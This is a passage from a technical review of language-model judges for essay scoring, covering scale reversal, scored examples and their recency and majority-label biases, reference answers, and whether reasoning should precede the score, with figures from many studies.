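Reversing the scale affects Gemma-4-31B's scores more than gpt-5.4's, although the two have similar flip agreement (0.808 and 0.819). Gemma's agreement is 0.977 when nothing changes, so nearly all of its disagreement comes from the reversal (0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169). For gpt-5.4, agreement is only 0.862 when nothing changes, so most of its disagreement would have occurred anyway. The reversal lowers its agreement by 0.043 (0.862 − 0.819), which the paper prints as 0.042, presumably because it subtracted before rounding.

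Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 34 of the 35 deficits were above zero, and 30 were above 0.02, the threshold Kim and colleagues treat as meaningful. The largest was 0.333, for Gemma on MT-Bench. MT-Bench used a 1-to-10 scale, where exact matches are harder, so its deficits are not comparable with those from the five-point scales. Larger models were not necessarily better, as Qwen3.5's 122-billion-parameter version had a larger deficit than its 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

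On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance, which require an overall impression. Kim and colleagues suggest that the deficit is smaller for criteria with an external reference, though they note that some of their other results don't fit this explanation. None of the texts were essays, but if the explanation is right and extends to essays, scores for organization or persuasiveness should be more sensitive to the direction of the scale than scores for use of a source text.

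Deficits persisted even when every level of the scale was described. The SummEval prompt described only the two ends, "very poor" and "excellent". BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark of varied tasks, has a written description for every level of every task, and its deficits ranged from 0.008 to 0.242.

The disagreement may come from the wording of the instructions rather than a preference for high numbers. The normal prompts also told the judge to give the top score only to nearly flawless work and to "score 4 or below" if a text had even a minor flaw. On a reversed scale, that instruction has to become "2 or above". Kim and colleagues say the two prompts differ only in the score scale, but they do not print the reversed one. Any instruction left in the original direction would have produced disagreement by itself. The measure also counts every mismatch equally, so it does not show whether scores moved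 by one point or four, or whether they mostly rose or fell.

Correcting for score changes between repeat runs would also improve the range comparisons. GPT-5-mini, the main judge in the range experiment, gave the same SummEval score on a second run only 79.6% of the time.

### Rankings and two-direction averages

Reversing the scale affected the ranking of systems less than it affected individual scores. On SummEval, the normal and reversed rankings of the summarization systems correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 (Kendall's tau), depending on the judge. Most of the reordering also occurs when the normal prompt is run twice. For gpt-5.4, the correlation was 0.837 between directions and about 0.82 between two normal runs. Only gpt-4o-mini had a noticeably lower correlation between directions than between normal runs, with a difference of 0.085.

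On BiGGen-Bench, five of the seven judges ranked the systems identically with both scale directions. For the other two, the top system changed, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.667 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.286 for gpt-4o-mini. But the benchmark compares only four systems, which make six pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.667. These results suggest that direction can change a ranking, but the sample is far too small to say how often it does.

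One remedy for the effect of scale direction is to score each text on both the normal and the reversed scale, convert the reversed score back, and average the two. Kim and colleagues found that, compared with a single run on the normal scale, this raised correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by at most 0.04. When the task was to pick the better of two responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations.

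But averaging two runs can help even without reversing the scale, so the two-direction average should be compared with the average of two runs in the same direction. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. The two-direction average did not clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark.

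On RewardBench, a set of paired responses, averaging Gemma's scores from both directions was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than using two normal runs. It was only 0.19 points more accurate than using two reversed runs, a difference well within the margin of error. The reversed scale worked better for that judge and benchmark, so comparing only with normal runs can make averaging both directions look more useful than it was. On SummEval, the same judge did slightly worse with both directions than with two normal runs.

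Averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales removes a bias completely only if the errors are equal and opposite after remapping, which isn't guaranteed. A judge that gives too many 4s on both scales would be too generous on the normal one and too harsh on the reversed one, but not necessarily by the same amount. Reversal is more useful for testing a judge than for producing its scores. The test takes three runs on a sample of essays, two normal and one reversed. If the remapped reversed scores agree with the normal scores much less than the two normal runs agree with each other, that is a sign that the judge relies partly on the numbers themselves.

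### Choosing a scale for essays

These experiments do not justify a general rule for scoring essays from 0 to 5 or on any other range. The evidence for 0 to 5 that uses human ratings comes from 150 short items, with fractional scores allowed, and the result reverses on chatbot replies. The evidence for 1 to 10 comes from one older model judging news summaries, and the advantage disappears when scores are averaged.

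When essays already have human marks, it makes sense for the model to use the same scale. The rubric's descriptions were written for that scale, and the scores can be compared without deciding whether a 7 out of 10 equals a 4 out of 6. An unusual official scale, such as the Brazilian one from 0 to 1000 in steps of 40, may be an exception, because the numbers a model tends to give may not be ones the scale permits. The model could instead give a level from 0 to 25, which is then multiplied by 40, but this would need testing on marked essays to see whether it improves the scores.

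If too many essays tie, averaging several runs or allowing half points is a safer first step than switching to a scale from 1 to 100, because the judge may never use most of that scale. Describing what earns the highest and lowest scores takes one sentence, and it reduced the judge's bias toward certain numbers in every case Kim and colleagues tested.

The firmest advice is not to treat converted scores from different scales as interchangeable, even with the same judge and the same texts. If one writer model's scores came from a 0-to-5 scale and another's from a 0-to-10 scale, a difference caused by the scales could easily be mistaken for a difference in writing ability.

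## Scored examples in the prompt

A rubric rarely specifies exactly where one score level ends and the next begins. Suppose a 3 for organization means "mostly clear order, some paragraphs drift" and a 2 means "order hard to follow in places". An essay with five paragraphs, two of which drift, could fit either description. If a teacher adds such an essay to the scoring prompt with a mark of 2, the example shows the judge that this much drift gets a 2 rather than a 3.

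The example's score, a 2, is also in the prompt. Language models tend to repeat what is in their input, so the judge may give more 2s to essays that look nothing like the example. The invented scores below illustrate both effects for six five-paragraph essays.

| Essay | Drifting paragraphs | Teacher's mark | Judge without the example | Judge learns the boundary | Judge repeats the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
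| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A judge that learns the boundary lowers its scores for C and D, the two essays that resemble the example, and leaves the others unchanged, which is useful calibration. A judge that repeats the example's mark also lowers B and raises F, which is bias. The average score is 2.33 in both cases, the same as the teacher's. But the first judge matches the teacher on all six essays, and the second on only four, the same number as without the example.

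Correcting the scores afterwards could not achieve the same calibration, because B and C both start with a 3 and any rule that converts old scores into new ones would give them the same new score. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays are enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove.

### Majority-label and recency bias

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described two ways in which examples in a prompt bias a language model's answers. The model is more likely to give the answer that appears most often among the examples (majority-label bias) and answers that appear near the end of the prompt (recency bias). The experiments used GPT-3 on tasks such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

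Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, looked for the same biases in essay scores. Three versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now outdated, scored 72 TOEFL11 essays, 24 from each of the collection's three levels. The versions were from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. In the examples, high essays were scored 4, medium essays 3 and low essays 2.

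Yoshida used every possible sequence of one, two or three such marks, 39 in all, with three different sets of essays for each. Together with one prompt without examples, that makes 118 prompts. (The abstract says 119, but 118 prompts, six models and 72 essays give exactly the 50,976 ratings that Yoshida reports.)

Separating the two biases requires comparing the right sequences. High-medium-low and low-medium-high contain the same marks and differ in the last one, so a difference in scores points to recency. High-high-low and high-low-low both end on a low mark, so a difference there points to the number of examples at each mark. A regression makes all such comparisons at once. For the prompts with three examples, Yoshida fitted this equation to each essay's scores:

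score / 5 = a + b₁·(number of highs) + b₂·(number of mediums) + b₃·(number of lows) + c₁·(last is high) + c₂·(last is medium) + c₃·(last is low)

Each "last is" term equals 1 if true and 0 if false. Yoshida then rescaled all six variables to the same spread. The b coefficients measure the effect of the counts, and the c coefficients measure the effect of the last mark. Because the three counts always add up to three, only the differences between coefficients are meaningful. The table shows these differences in points on the five-point scale, along with the effect on QWK from a second regression.

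| Judge | Low last instead of high last: score | One low instead of one high, same last mark: score | Low last instead of high last: QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | −0.27 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | −0.33 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | −0.38 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

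GPT-3.5 showed a clear recency bias. It scored an essay about a third of a point lower when the last example in the prompt had a low mark instead of a high one, even though the examples had the same set of marks in both cases. In GPT-4, the effect was tiny or absent.

The evidence for majority-label bias is much weaker. Yoshida uses the term for any effect, in either direction, of the number of examples with a given mark. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, more low-scored examples were associated with slightly higher scores, the opposite of what would happen if the model repeated the most common mark. Perhaps an ordinary essay looked better next to several weak ones.

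The last column shows why better agreement does not prove that a judge has learned from its examples. Putting a low-scoring example last raised QWK for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and lowered it for the November version. Yoshida points out that without examples, the June version scored too high and the November version too low. A bias towards low scores therefore offset the June version's error and increased the November version's.

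The June 2023 version of GPT-4 agreed best with the human raters on average and varied least with the examples, although it was the oldest of the three. The January 2024 version did best with no examples at all. On average, the examples' marks and their order explained only 14% to 30% of the variation in an essay's scores. Much of the rest may depend on which essays served as examples, but Yoshida did not analyse their content.

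### A reference answer with a mark

A more recent experiment compares a marked example with other changes to the prompt. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a different team from the one that compared score ranges, began with a prompt that listed levels 1 to 5 in ascending order and contained no reference answer. They then made three kinds of change:

- They listed the levels from 5 down to 1, or shuffled them.
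- They replaced the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v).
- They added a reference answer to the same request, with a mark attached.

The texts were chatbot responses to varied requests, not essays. Five judges scored them at temperature 0, writing feedback before each score. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on two collections, BiGGen-Bench (before the slash) and FLASK (after it).

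| Judge | Levels 5 to 1 | Levels shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 / 23 | 23 / 25 | 18 / 18 | 17 / 16 | 46 / 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 / 22 | 31 / 33 | 20 / 18 | 20 / 18 | 39 / 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 / 26 | 26 / 30 | 25 / 24 | 29 / 28 | 38 / 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 / 32 | 35 / 37 | 31 / 28 | 33 / 34 | 36 / 41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31 / 27 | 28 / 33 | 25 / 26 | 22 / 23 | 35 / 49 |

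The reference answer changed the most scores in nine of the ten combinations of judge and collection. The exception was Qwen3-8B on BiGGen-Bench, where reversing the levels changed more. It also moved scores further. On FLASK, the average shift was 0.57 to 0.72 points, depending on the judge, compared with 0.20 to 0.44 for the other changes. The other two collections, MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, have no reference answers. On MT-Bench, Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores.

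These percentages include an unknown amount of random variation, because Li and colleagues did not report how many scores change when the original prompt is run twice. Many of the score changes had little effect on how the texts ranked. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen-Bench was 0.57 with the original prompt and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the reordered levels and new labels.

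Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats such as letters or descending levels, but the benefit depends on the model doing the scoring. On all four collections, letters raised DeepSeek-V3's rank correlation with the reference scores and lowered Qwen3-8B's. The reference scores for two of those collections came from GPT-4.1 rather than from people.

The prompt with the reference answer differs from the original in two ways, since it adds both an answer and a mark. The judge can see from a good answer what the request called for, so a changed score may well be a better one. Agreement with human scores was among the highest when the prompt included a reference answer marked 5.

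Reference answers marked 1 to 4 look more like a source of bias. When given one, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give similar scores to the texts they were judging. This is the same repetition as in the invented example above, in models newer than Yoshida's. However, a single example's mark is both the most common mark and the last one, so the experiment cannot separate the two biases. The quality of the reference answers also changed with their marks. The answers marked 5 came with the collections, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker ones to fit the lower marks.

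Li and colleagues conclude that a reference answer should be one that earns full marks, but this advice is doubtful for essays. A factual request may have one correct answer that every good response resembles, while two excellent essays on phones in schools can take opposite sides. A top essay also doesn't help the judge distinguish a 2 from a 3.

Judges can follow a reference even when it is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. The average error of the models' combined marks was 13% of the available marks without a solution, 8% with the correct solution, and 32% with a deliberately falsified one. The rank correlation with human marks changed much less, falling from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77 with the false one. The false solution therefore mainly made the marking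 harsher, though it also made the models' ranking of the answers less like the human ranking.

### Examples for essays with current judges

The most encouraging result on student writing comes from *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-OSS-120B scored 1,500 stories by US students in grades 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The students had read a passage and retold or continued its story, with one task per grade.

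The researchers tested examples in an ordinary prompt, which paired each example with its score, and in a structured prompt. The structured prompt defined the quality to assess, described the task, and told the judge how to get from evidence in the text to a score. Its examples covered every score level, and each came with the evidence found in the story and the reason for its score. When a story was close to a boundary, the judge also had to explain why the neighbouring level fitted less well.

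| Grade | Prompt | QWK, no examples | QWK, examples | Rank correlation, no examples | Rank correlation, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 6 | Structured | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 7 | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 7 | Structured | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 8 | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 8 | Structured | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

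Examples without explanations raised QWK by 0.06 to 0.07 but improved the ranking of the stories only slightly. Examples with explanations improved both considerably, so they probably helped the judge distinguish the score levels.

The explanations may not account for all of the improvement. Xiong and colleagues also believe their framework leads to better-chosen examples, so the two prompts may have differed in their stories as well as their explanations. Testing the structured prompt on the same stories with and without the explanations would show how much the explanations helped.

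Yeadon and colleagues got a very different result with physics essays at Durham University. They gave the five models a marking guide, either alone or with five scored scripts from across the range of human marks. Each script contained five short essays and had one overall mark out of 100. With the guide alone, the models' average mark was 53.6, below the human average of 66.3. The examples raised it to 64.0, and the average error of the five models' combined mark fell from 12.9 points to 3.2. But the standard deviation also fell, from 9.8 to 4.3, compared with 6.1 for the human marks, and the rank correlation with the human marks stayed close to zero.

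An error of 3.2 points is probably larger than a judge would have made by giving every script a 66, though it looks small next to the 6.8 points by which two human markers differed on average. A rough calculation from the published spread and reliability of the human marks suggests that the five markers' average varied across scripts with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a constant 66 would have been wrong by only about 2.3 points on average. By the same calculation, the marks on the lowest and highest examples were only about 10 points apart, which may be why the models' marks bunched together.

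The human markers did not agree on how to rank the scripts, so the scored examples could hardly have taught these models a shared standard for ranking them. The markers' scores correlated at 0.05 on average, whereas the two raters of the US stories reached a QWK of 0.94 or more.

### How many examples, and which ones

There is no agreed number of scored examples to include when a model grades essays. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) tested several numbers with Llama 3.3 70B on up to 101 school-leaving exams. QWK for the final grade was 0.29 without examples. It rose to 0.48 when the prompt included the marked exam most similar to the one being graded, but four similar exams gave 0.47 and seven gave 0.38. When the examples covered every grade, five gave 0.46 and ten gave 0.34.

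More examples therefore do not always help, but these differences are uncertain because most results come from single runs and one person graded each exam. For the longer of the two exam texts, two runs that nominally used the same three examples had QWKs of 0.36 and 0.50 on language marks. Kubesch and colleagues doubt the result of 0.48 because the same run did worse on several individual criteria.

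Results for other kinds of text are mixed. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, asked five open-weight models to assign texts to reading levels. One example per level helped substantially, and a second or third added little. For short answers, *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) reports that GPT-4o did best with ten examples, the most the researchers tried. They then used ten with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 without testing other numbers. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, GPT-4o's marks for middling and weak answers were further from the human marks with one example than with none.

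Part of the disagreement may come from counting examples without considering what each one adds. A scale with five levels has four boundaries, and a single example can clarify at most one or two of them. Ten examples that all fall in the middle of their levels may clarify none. The mix of scores among the examples also suggests how common each score is, which a prompt can state directly.

Some researchers leave scored examples out of the prompt. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used none with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, partly because the choice of examples can cause large differences in performance. But the three studies it cites for this are from 2021 and 2022, before any of these models existed.

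### Whether order still matters

Kubesch and colleagues also varied the order of the examples. Llama 3.3 70B graded each example itself and then received the correct grade before the next one. When five examples ran from the best exam to the worst, the model graded the remaining exams too harshly. When they ran from worst to best, it graded too generously. Both results fit recency bias. With two mixed orders, which both ended on an average exam, the model did worse on very good and very bad exams, as expected if the last grade pulled scores towards the middle.

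Recency bias therefore probably persists in models newer than GPT-3.5, though its size is unknown because Kubesch and colleagues give no figures for the effect of order. No study appears to have repeated Yoshida's full set of sequences with the newest models. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Yeadon and colleagues reported results for different orders, so their experiments do not show whether GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5.2 has the bias.

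### Separating calibration from bias

A teacher can check for recency bias by reversing the order of the examples. Reversal adds no information about the boundaries between marks, so the scores should change no more than they do between repeat runs. To check for majority-label bias, the teacher can include one example twice. If scores then move towards that example's mark, the judge is responding to how often the mark appears.

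Replacing the borderline example with a clearer one at the same level tests what the judge learned from it. In the invented case, the teacher could replace the essay that has two drifting paragraphs with one that has three, also marked 2. The judge already gave such essays a 2, so the new example gives no new information about how to score C and D, and they should go back to a 3. If they stay at 2, the example's mark is probably the cause.

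Changing the mark on an example is a poor test of bias, because some scores should change with it. If the teacher decides that the borderline essay deserves a 3, the judge should move the boundary, and the scores of C and D should rise. The essays to check are A and F, which are far from that boundary and should keep their scores whichever mark the example has.

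## Reasoning before the score

Xiong and colleagues' structured prompt gave GPT-OSS-120B explained examples and a matching instruction to write down, for each new story, the evidence it observed, then a rationale linking that evidence to a score level, and only then the score. Other scoring prompts ask for the score first or for the score alone.

### Four procedures on one essay

Suppose a student writes this short essay:

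> Schools should ban phones. In my class, people watch videos and miss what the teacher says. Phones are also expensive. A ban would help everyone learn.

The rubric awards a 3 for "a clear position with relevant support" and a 2 for "a clear position with support that is thin or partly irrelevant". The table shows invented replies under four procedures.

| Procedure | What the judge writes, in order |
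|---|---|
| Score only | 3 |
| Score, then explanation | 3. The position is clear, and a classroom example supports it. |
| Explanation, then score | The position is clear, but the cost of phones is no reason for schools to ban them. 2 |
| Findings, then score | Position: clear. Relevant reasons: 1. Irrelevant reasons: 1. Score: 2 |

A real judge might give the same score all four times. In the last procedure, the judge fills in a fixed form, then a second request or an arithmetic rule turns the entries into a score.

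### How earlier text affects the score

Because a language model writes its reply in sequence, a score can depend only on the scoring prompt and on the text before it. With x for the scoring prompt, s for the score and e for the explanation, the probability of a whole reply is

score first: P(s | x) × P(e | x, s)

explanation first: P(e | x) × P(s | x, e)

A model's written explanation can affect its score only if the explanation comes first. The remark about the cost of phones is then part of the input from which the model computes the probabilities of a 2 and a 3.

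Asking for an explanation can change the score even when the model gives the score first, because the request is part of the prompt. If one reply covers several criteria, the explanation of the first score comes before the second score and can influence it.

The argument for having the judge model explain first is that it can then base its score on the evidence it has written out. Each token takes another pass through the network, so the explanation also adds computation before the score. If the score comes first and is wrong, the explanation may simply justify it.

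The argument against is that one early remark can decide the score. Suppose the judge opens with the irrelevant cost of phones in 55% of runs and with the classroom example in the other 45%. After the first remark it gives a 2 with a probability of 0.95, and after the second it gives a 3 with the same probability. Over many runs, the probability of a 2 is

0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.545

The average score is about 2.46, which correctly marks the essay as borderline. But after any single explanation, the probability-weighted average is either 2.05 or 2.95. At temperature 0, the judge usually opens with the same remark each time, and its probabilities make the essay look like a clear 2. This narrows the range of plausible scores for one essay, unlike compression, which narrows the spread of scores across essays.

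### Experiments on the order

Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, compared the orders on the eight essay tasks of the original ASAP collection, using Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, as the judge. For each procedure, they tried several wordings and personas, such as a teacher's assistant, and kept the combination that did best on a separate set of essays.

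| Procedure | Rubric in the prompt | Average QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 0.529 |
| Score, then explanation | Yes | 0.513 |
| Explanation, then score | Yes | 0.533 |
| Score, then feedback for the student | Yes | 0.517 |
| Feedback, then score | Yes | 0.527 |
| Analysis, then feedback, then score | Yes | 0.533 |

(The paper's text gives 0.553 for the two best procedures, but the figures for the eight tasks average 0.533.)

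The score-only row is a poor baseline because its prompt gave the score range without the rubric, so the second and third rows are a fairer comparison. Between those two, explaining first raised QWK by 0.02 on average and helped on six of the eight tasks, with differences from −0.036 to +0.071. This is only weak support for explaining first, because the selected wordings and personas may also have differed between the two rows, and adding a persona could raise QWK by about 0.03, more than the change of order did.

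An older experiment on news summaries and dialogue replies shows how much the request alone can matter. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate each text 20 times and averaged the ratings. The table gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings, averaged here over the four qualities in each collection.

| Instruction | Summaries | Dialogue replies |
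|---|---|---|
| Give only a number | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Answer freely | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.52 | 0.60 |

With the free instruction, GPT-3.5 still mostly returned a bare number, yet its ratings agreed better with the human ones. Asking for an explanation after the rating improved agreement further on the summaries, although the explanation came too late to affect the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest, without testing the idea, that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human judgment. They found no clear winner between explaining first and explaining afterwards. For the relevance of summaries, agreement with the human ratings was 0.51 when the model explained afterwards and 0.44 when it explained first.

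Asking for a justification also shifted the argument ratings in Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' experiment. Switching from "score only" to "explanation, then score" changes both the instruction and the text before the score. Adding "score, then explanation" as a third condition helps separate their effects.

### Fewer plausible scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much writing an explanation first narrows a model's probability distribution over scores. Four models scored pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution for a reply averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points after one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

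The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs in which the better reply got the higher score, with ties counting as half. The first two results columns use the most probable score, and the last two use the probability-weighted average.

| Judge | Most probable, explanation first | Most probable, no explanation | Average, explanation first | Average, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
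| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

For the three small judges, explaining first did the most harm when the researchers used the average, because the average depends on the spread of probabilities. For GPT-4o, explaining first made little difference, though it helped slightly when only the most probable score counted. Most people who use models to score essays see only the generated score, so the losses in the last two columns matter less to them.

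Explanations helped more when the judge had to pick the better of two replies than when it scored each one. On MT-Bench, Prometheus chose correctly 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one, using the average.

Wang, Zhang and Choi generated each explanation at temperature 0, so their figures leave out the variation that different explanations would have added. Sampling several explanations and averaging the scores could capture some of that variation, but would take several times as much computation.

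### Collecting findings first

Filling in a form may reduce the influence of the judge's opening remark, because the judge has to check every item regardless of what it wrote first. *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring* (2024) tested an early version of this idea, scoring separate qualities and then combining the scores. On the original ASAP essays, this raised ChatGPT's average QWK only from 0.407 to 0.430. It helped on six of the eight tasks, but on the eighth task QWK fell from 0.527 to 0.157. On TOEFL11, it raised the QWK of Llama 2 13B from 0.238 to 0.567.

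*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits scoring into two requests. In the first, the model extracts the components that the rubric mentions and enters them in a form. For a science answer, the form records whether there is a valid conclusion and how many improvements to the experiment the student suggests. In the second, the model receives the completed form, the rubric and the original answer, and gives the score.

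The essay test used 1,785 essays from the first ASAP task, averaging about 350 words. In each pair of values, the first is for direct scoring and the second is for AutoSCORE.

| Judge | QWK | Exact agreement | Rank correlation | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.251 → 0.344 | 28.0% → 26.9% | 0.343 → 0.453 | 1.08 → 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.135 → 0.193 | 12.8% → 16.5% | 0.301 → 0.273 | 1.36 → 1.22 |
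| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.428 → 0.575 | 34.0% → 48.8% | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.86 → 0.61 |

QWK rose for all three judges, but for different reasons. Llama 3.1 70B's rank correlation barely changed. By Uto's formula, most of its gain came from a better level and spread of scores. GPT-4o ranked the essays noticeably better, yet its exact agreement fell slightly. (The paper's text reports a 26.9% rise in GPT-4o's accuracy, apparently a misreading of the 0.269 in its own results table.)

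The paper treats direct scoring as AutoSCORE without the extraction step, but the two methods also differ in other ways. AutoSCORE makes two requests instead of one, and the researchers wrote each form by hand, which adds their own reading of the rubric. The second request also includes an instruction to resolve ambiguities in favour of the rubric's definitions. No condition had the model write an ordinary explanation before the score, so the gains can't be credited to the form itself. A fairer test would give a single-request judge the same form and instructions, and compare it with a judge that writes a free-form explanation of similar length.

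Extraction can also introduce errors. On short biology answers, where scoring amounts to counting correct elements, AutoSCORE lowered Llama 3.1 70B's exact agreement from 81.6% to 73.9%. Two annotators checked the extracted components for samples of the science and biology answers, and their counts matched AutoSCORE's exactly in 72% to 90% of cases, depending on the component. The paper reports no such check for the essays, where components are harder to identify.

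Findings can also keep a judge from scoring an essay too high. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) uses findings about critical-thinking essays, such as whether the claim is explicit and whether the evidence connects to it. In one example, an essay reaches a conclusion without fully developing its reasoning, and the findings support a label below the top one. The example does not show how often findings correct a score.

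### Rationales from models and human raters

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares seven language models' explanations of their scores with a human examiner's. Thirty US college students wrote an email in Chinese on climate change, and the models scored the emails from 0 to 6. The researchers used SBERT to measure how similar each model's rationale was to the examiner's.

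| Model | QWK with the examiner | Similarity of rationales, same score | Similarity of rationales, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For six of the seven models in Hua and colleagues' study, rationales were more similar to the examiner's on average when the scores differed by a point than when they matched, although Hua and colleagues conclude that the reverse was consistently true. Similarity was lower for scores two points apart, but only four models had such cases, with two to four emails each. GPT-4o agreed best with the examiner's scores, but its rationales resembled the examiner's less than o1's did.

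The similarity measure may be part of the problem. SBERT can rate "the paragraphs follow a clear order" and "the paragraphs follow no clear order" as similar because they use nearly the same words, even though they justify different scores. The researchers also deleted all non-English characters before comparing the rationales, which removed any Chinese phrases quoted as evidence. The study had only one examiner's rationales, for 30 emails, so it could not establish how similar two competent examiners' rationales would be.

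A model's rationale would not prove how it reached its score, even if it matched an examiner's perfectly. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) gave a language model essays with their scores attached and asked it to explain the scores. A model can therefore write reasons for a score it did not choose. An explanation written before the score can influence it, but the model still sees the whole essay and may respond to its length or vocabulary without mentioning either.

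Editing the essay is a better test. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) compares a model's scores for original essays with its scores for edited versions, such as ones with errors corrected. If the judge's explanation for a low score is the remark about the cost of phones, replacing that remark with a relevant reason should raise the score. If the score stays the same, the stated reason probably mattered little. Another test is to edit the explanation before the judge gives a score. If reversing the verdict on the essay's reasons doesn't change the score, the explanation had little influence on it.

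Rationales are still worth reading. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends having experts review them as part of the evidence for a scoring system. A reviewer can quickly spot errors in them, such as a claim that an essay ignores counterarguments when its third paragraph answers two.

### Models that reason before every answer

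Many recent models generate reasoning before their visible reply, often without showing it in full. They do so even when the prompt requests only a score. Whether the score or the explanation comes first in the reply probably matters less for these models, because both come after the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, is one of these models, so it could settle on a score before writing the first line of evidence.

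Providers often let users choose how much a model reasons, but they don't always let users turn reasoning off. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) notes that the interface for Claude Opus 5.5 has no setting to do so. That model's scores with and without reasoning therefore can't be compared cleanly.

No 2026 study appears to have scored the same essays with one model at several reasoning settings. The closest result on essays covers only the lowest setting. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on 899 English answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. The prompt asked only for a mark. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 had an average QWK of 0.75 with the two examiners, whose QWK with each other was 0.65.

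A current model can therefore mark essays well without writing reasons, though the result covers only eight questions. The researchers work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's own mock exams. They did not test GPT-5.5 at higher reasoning settings, where it might have done better or worse.

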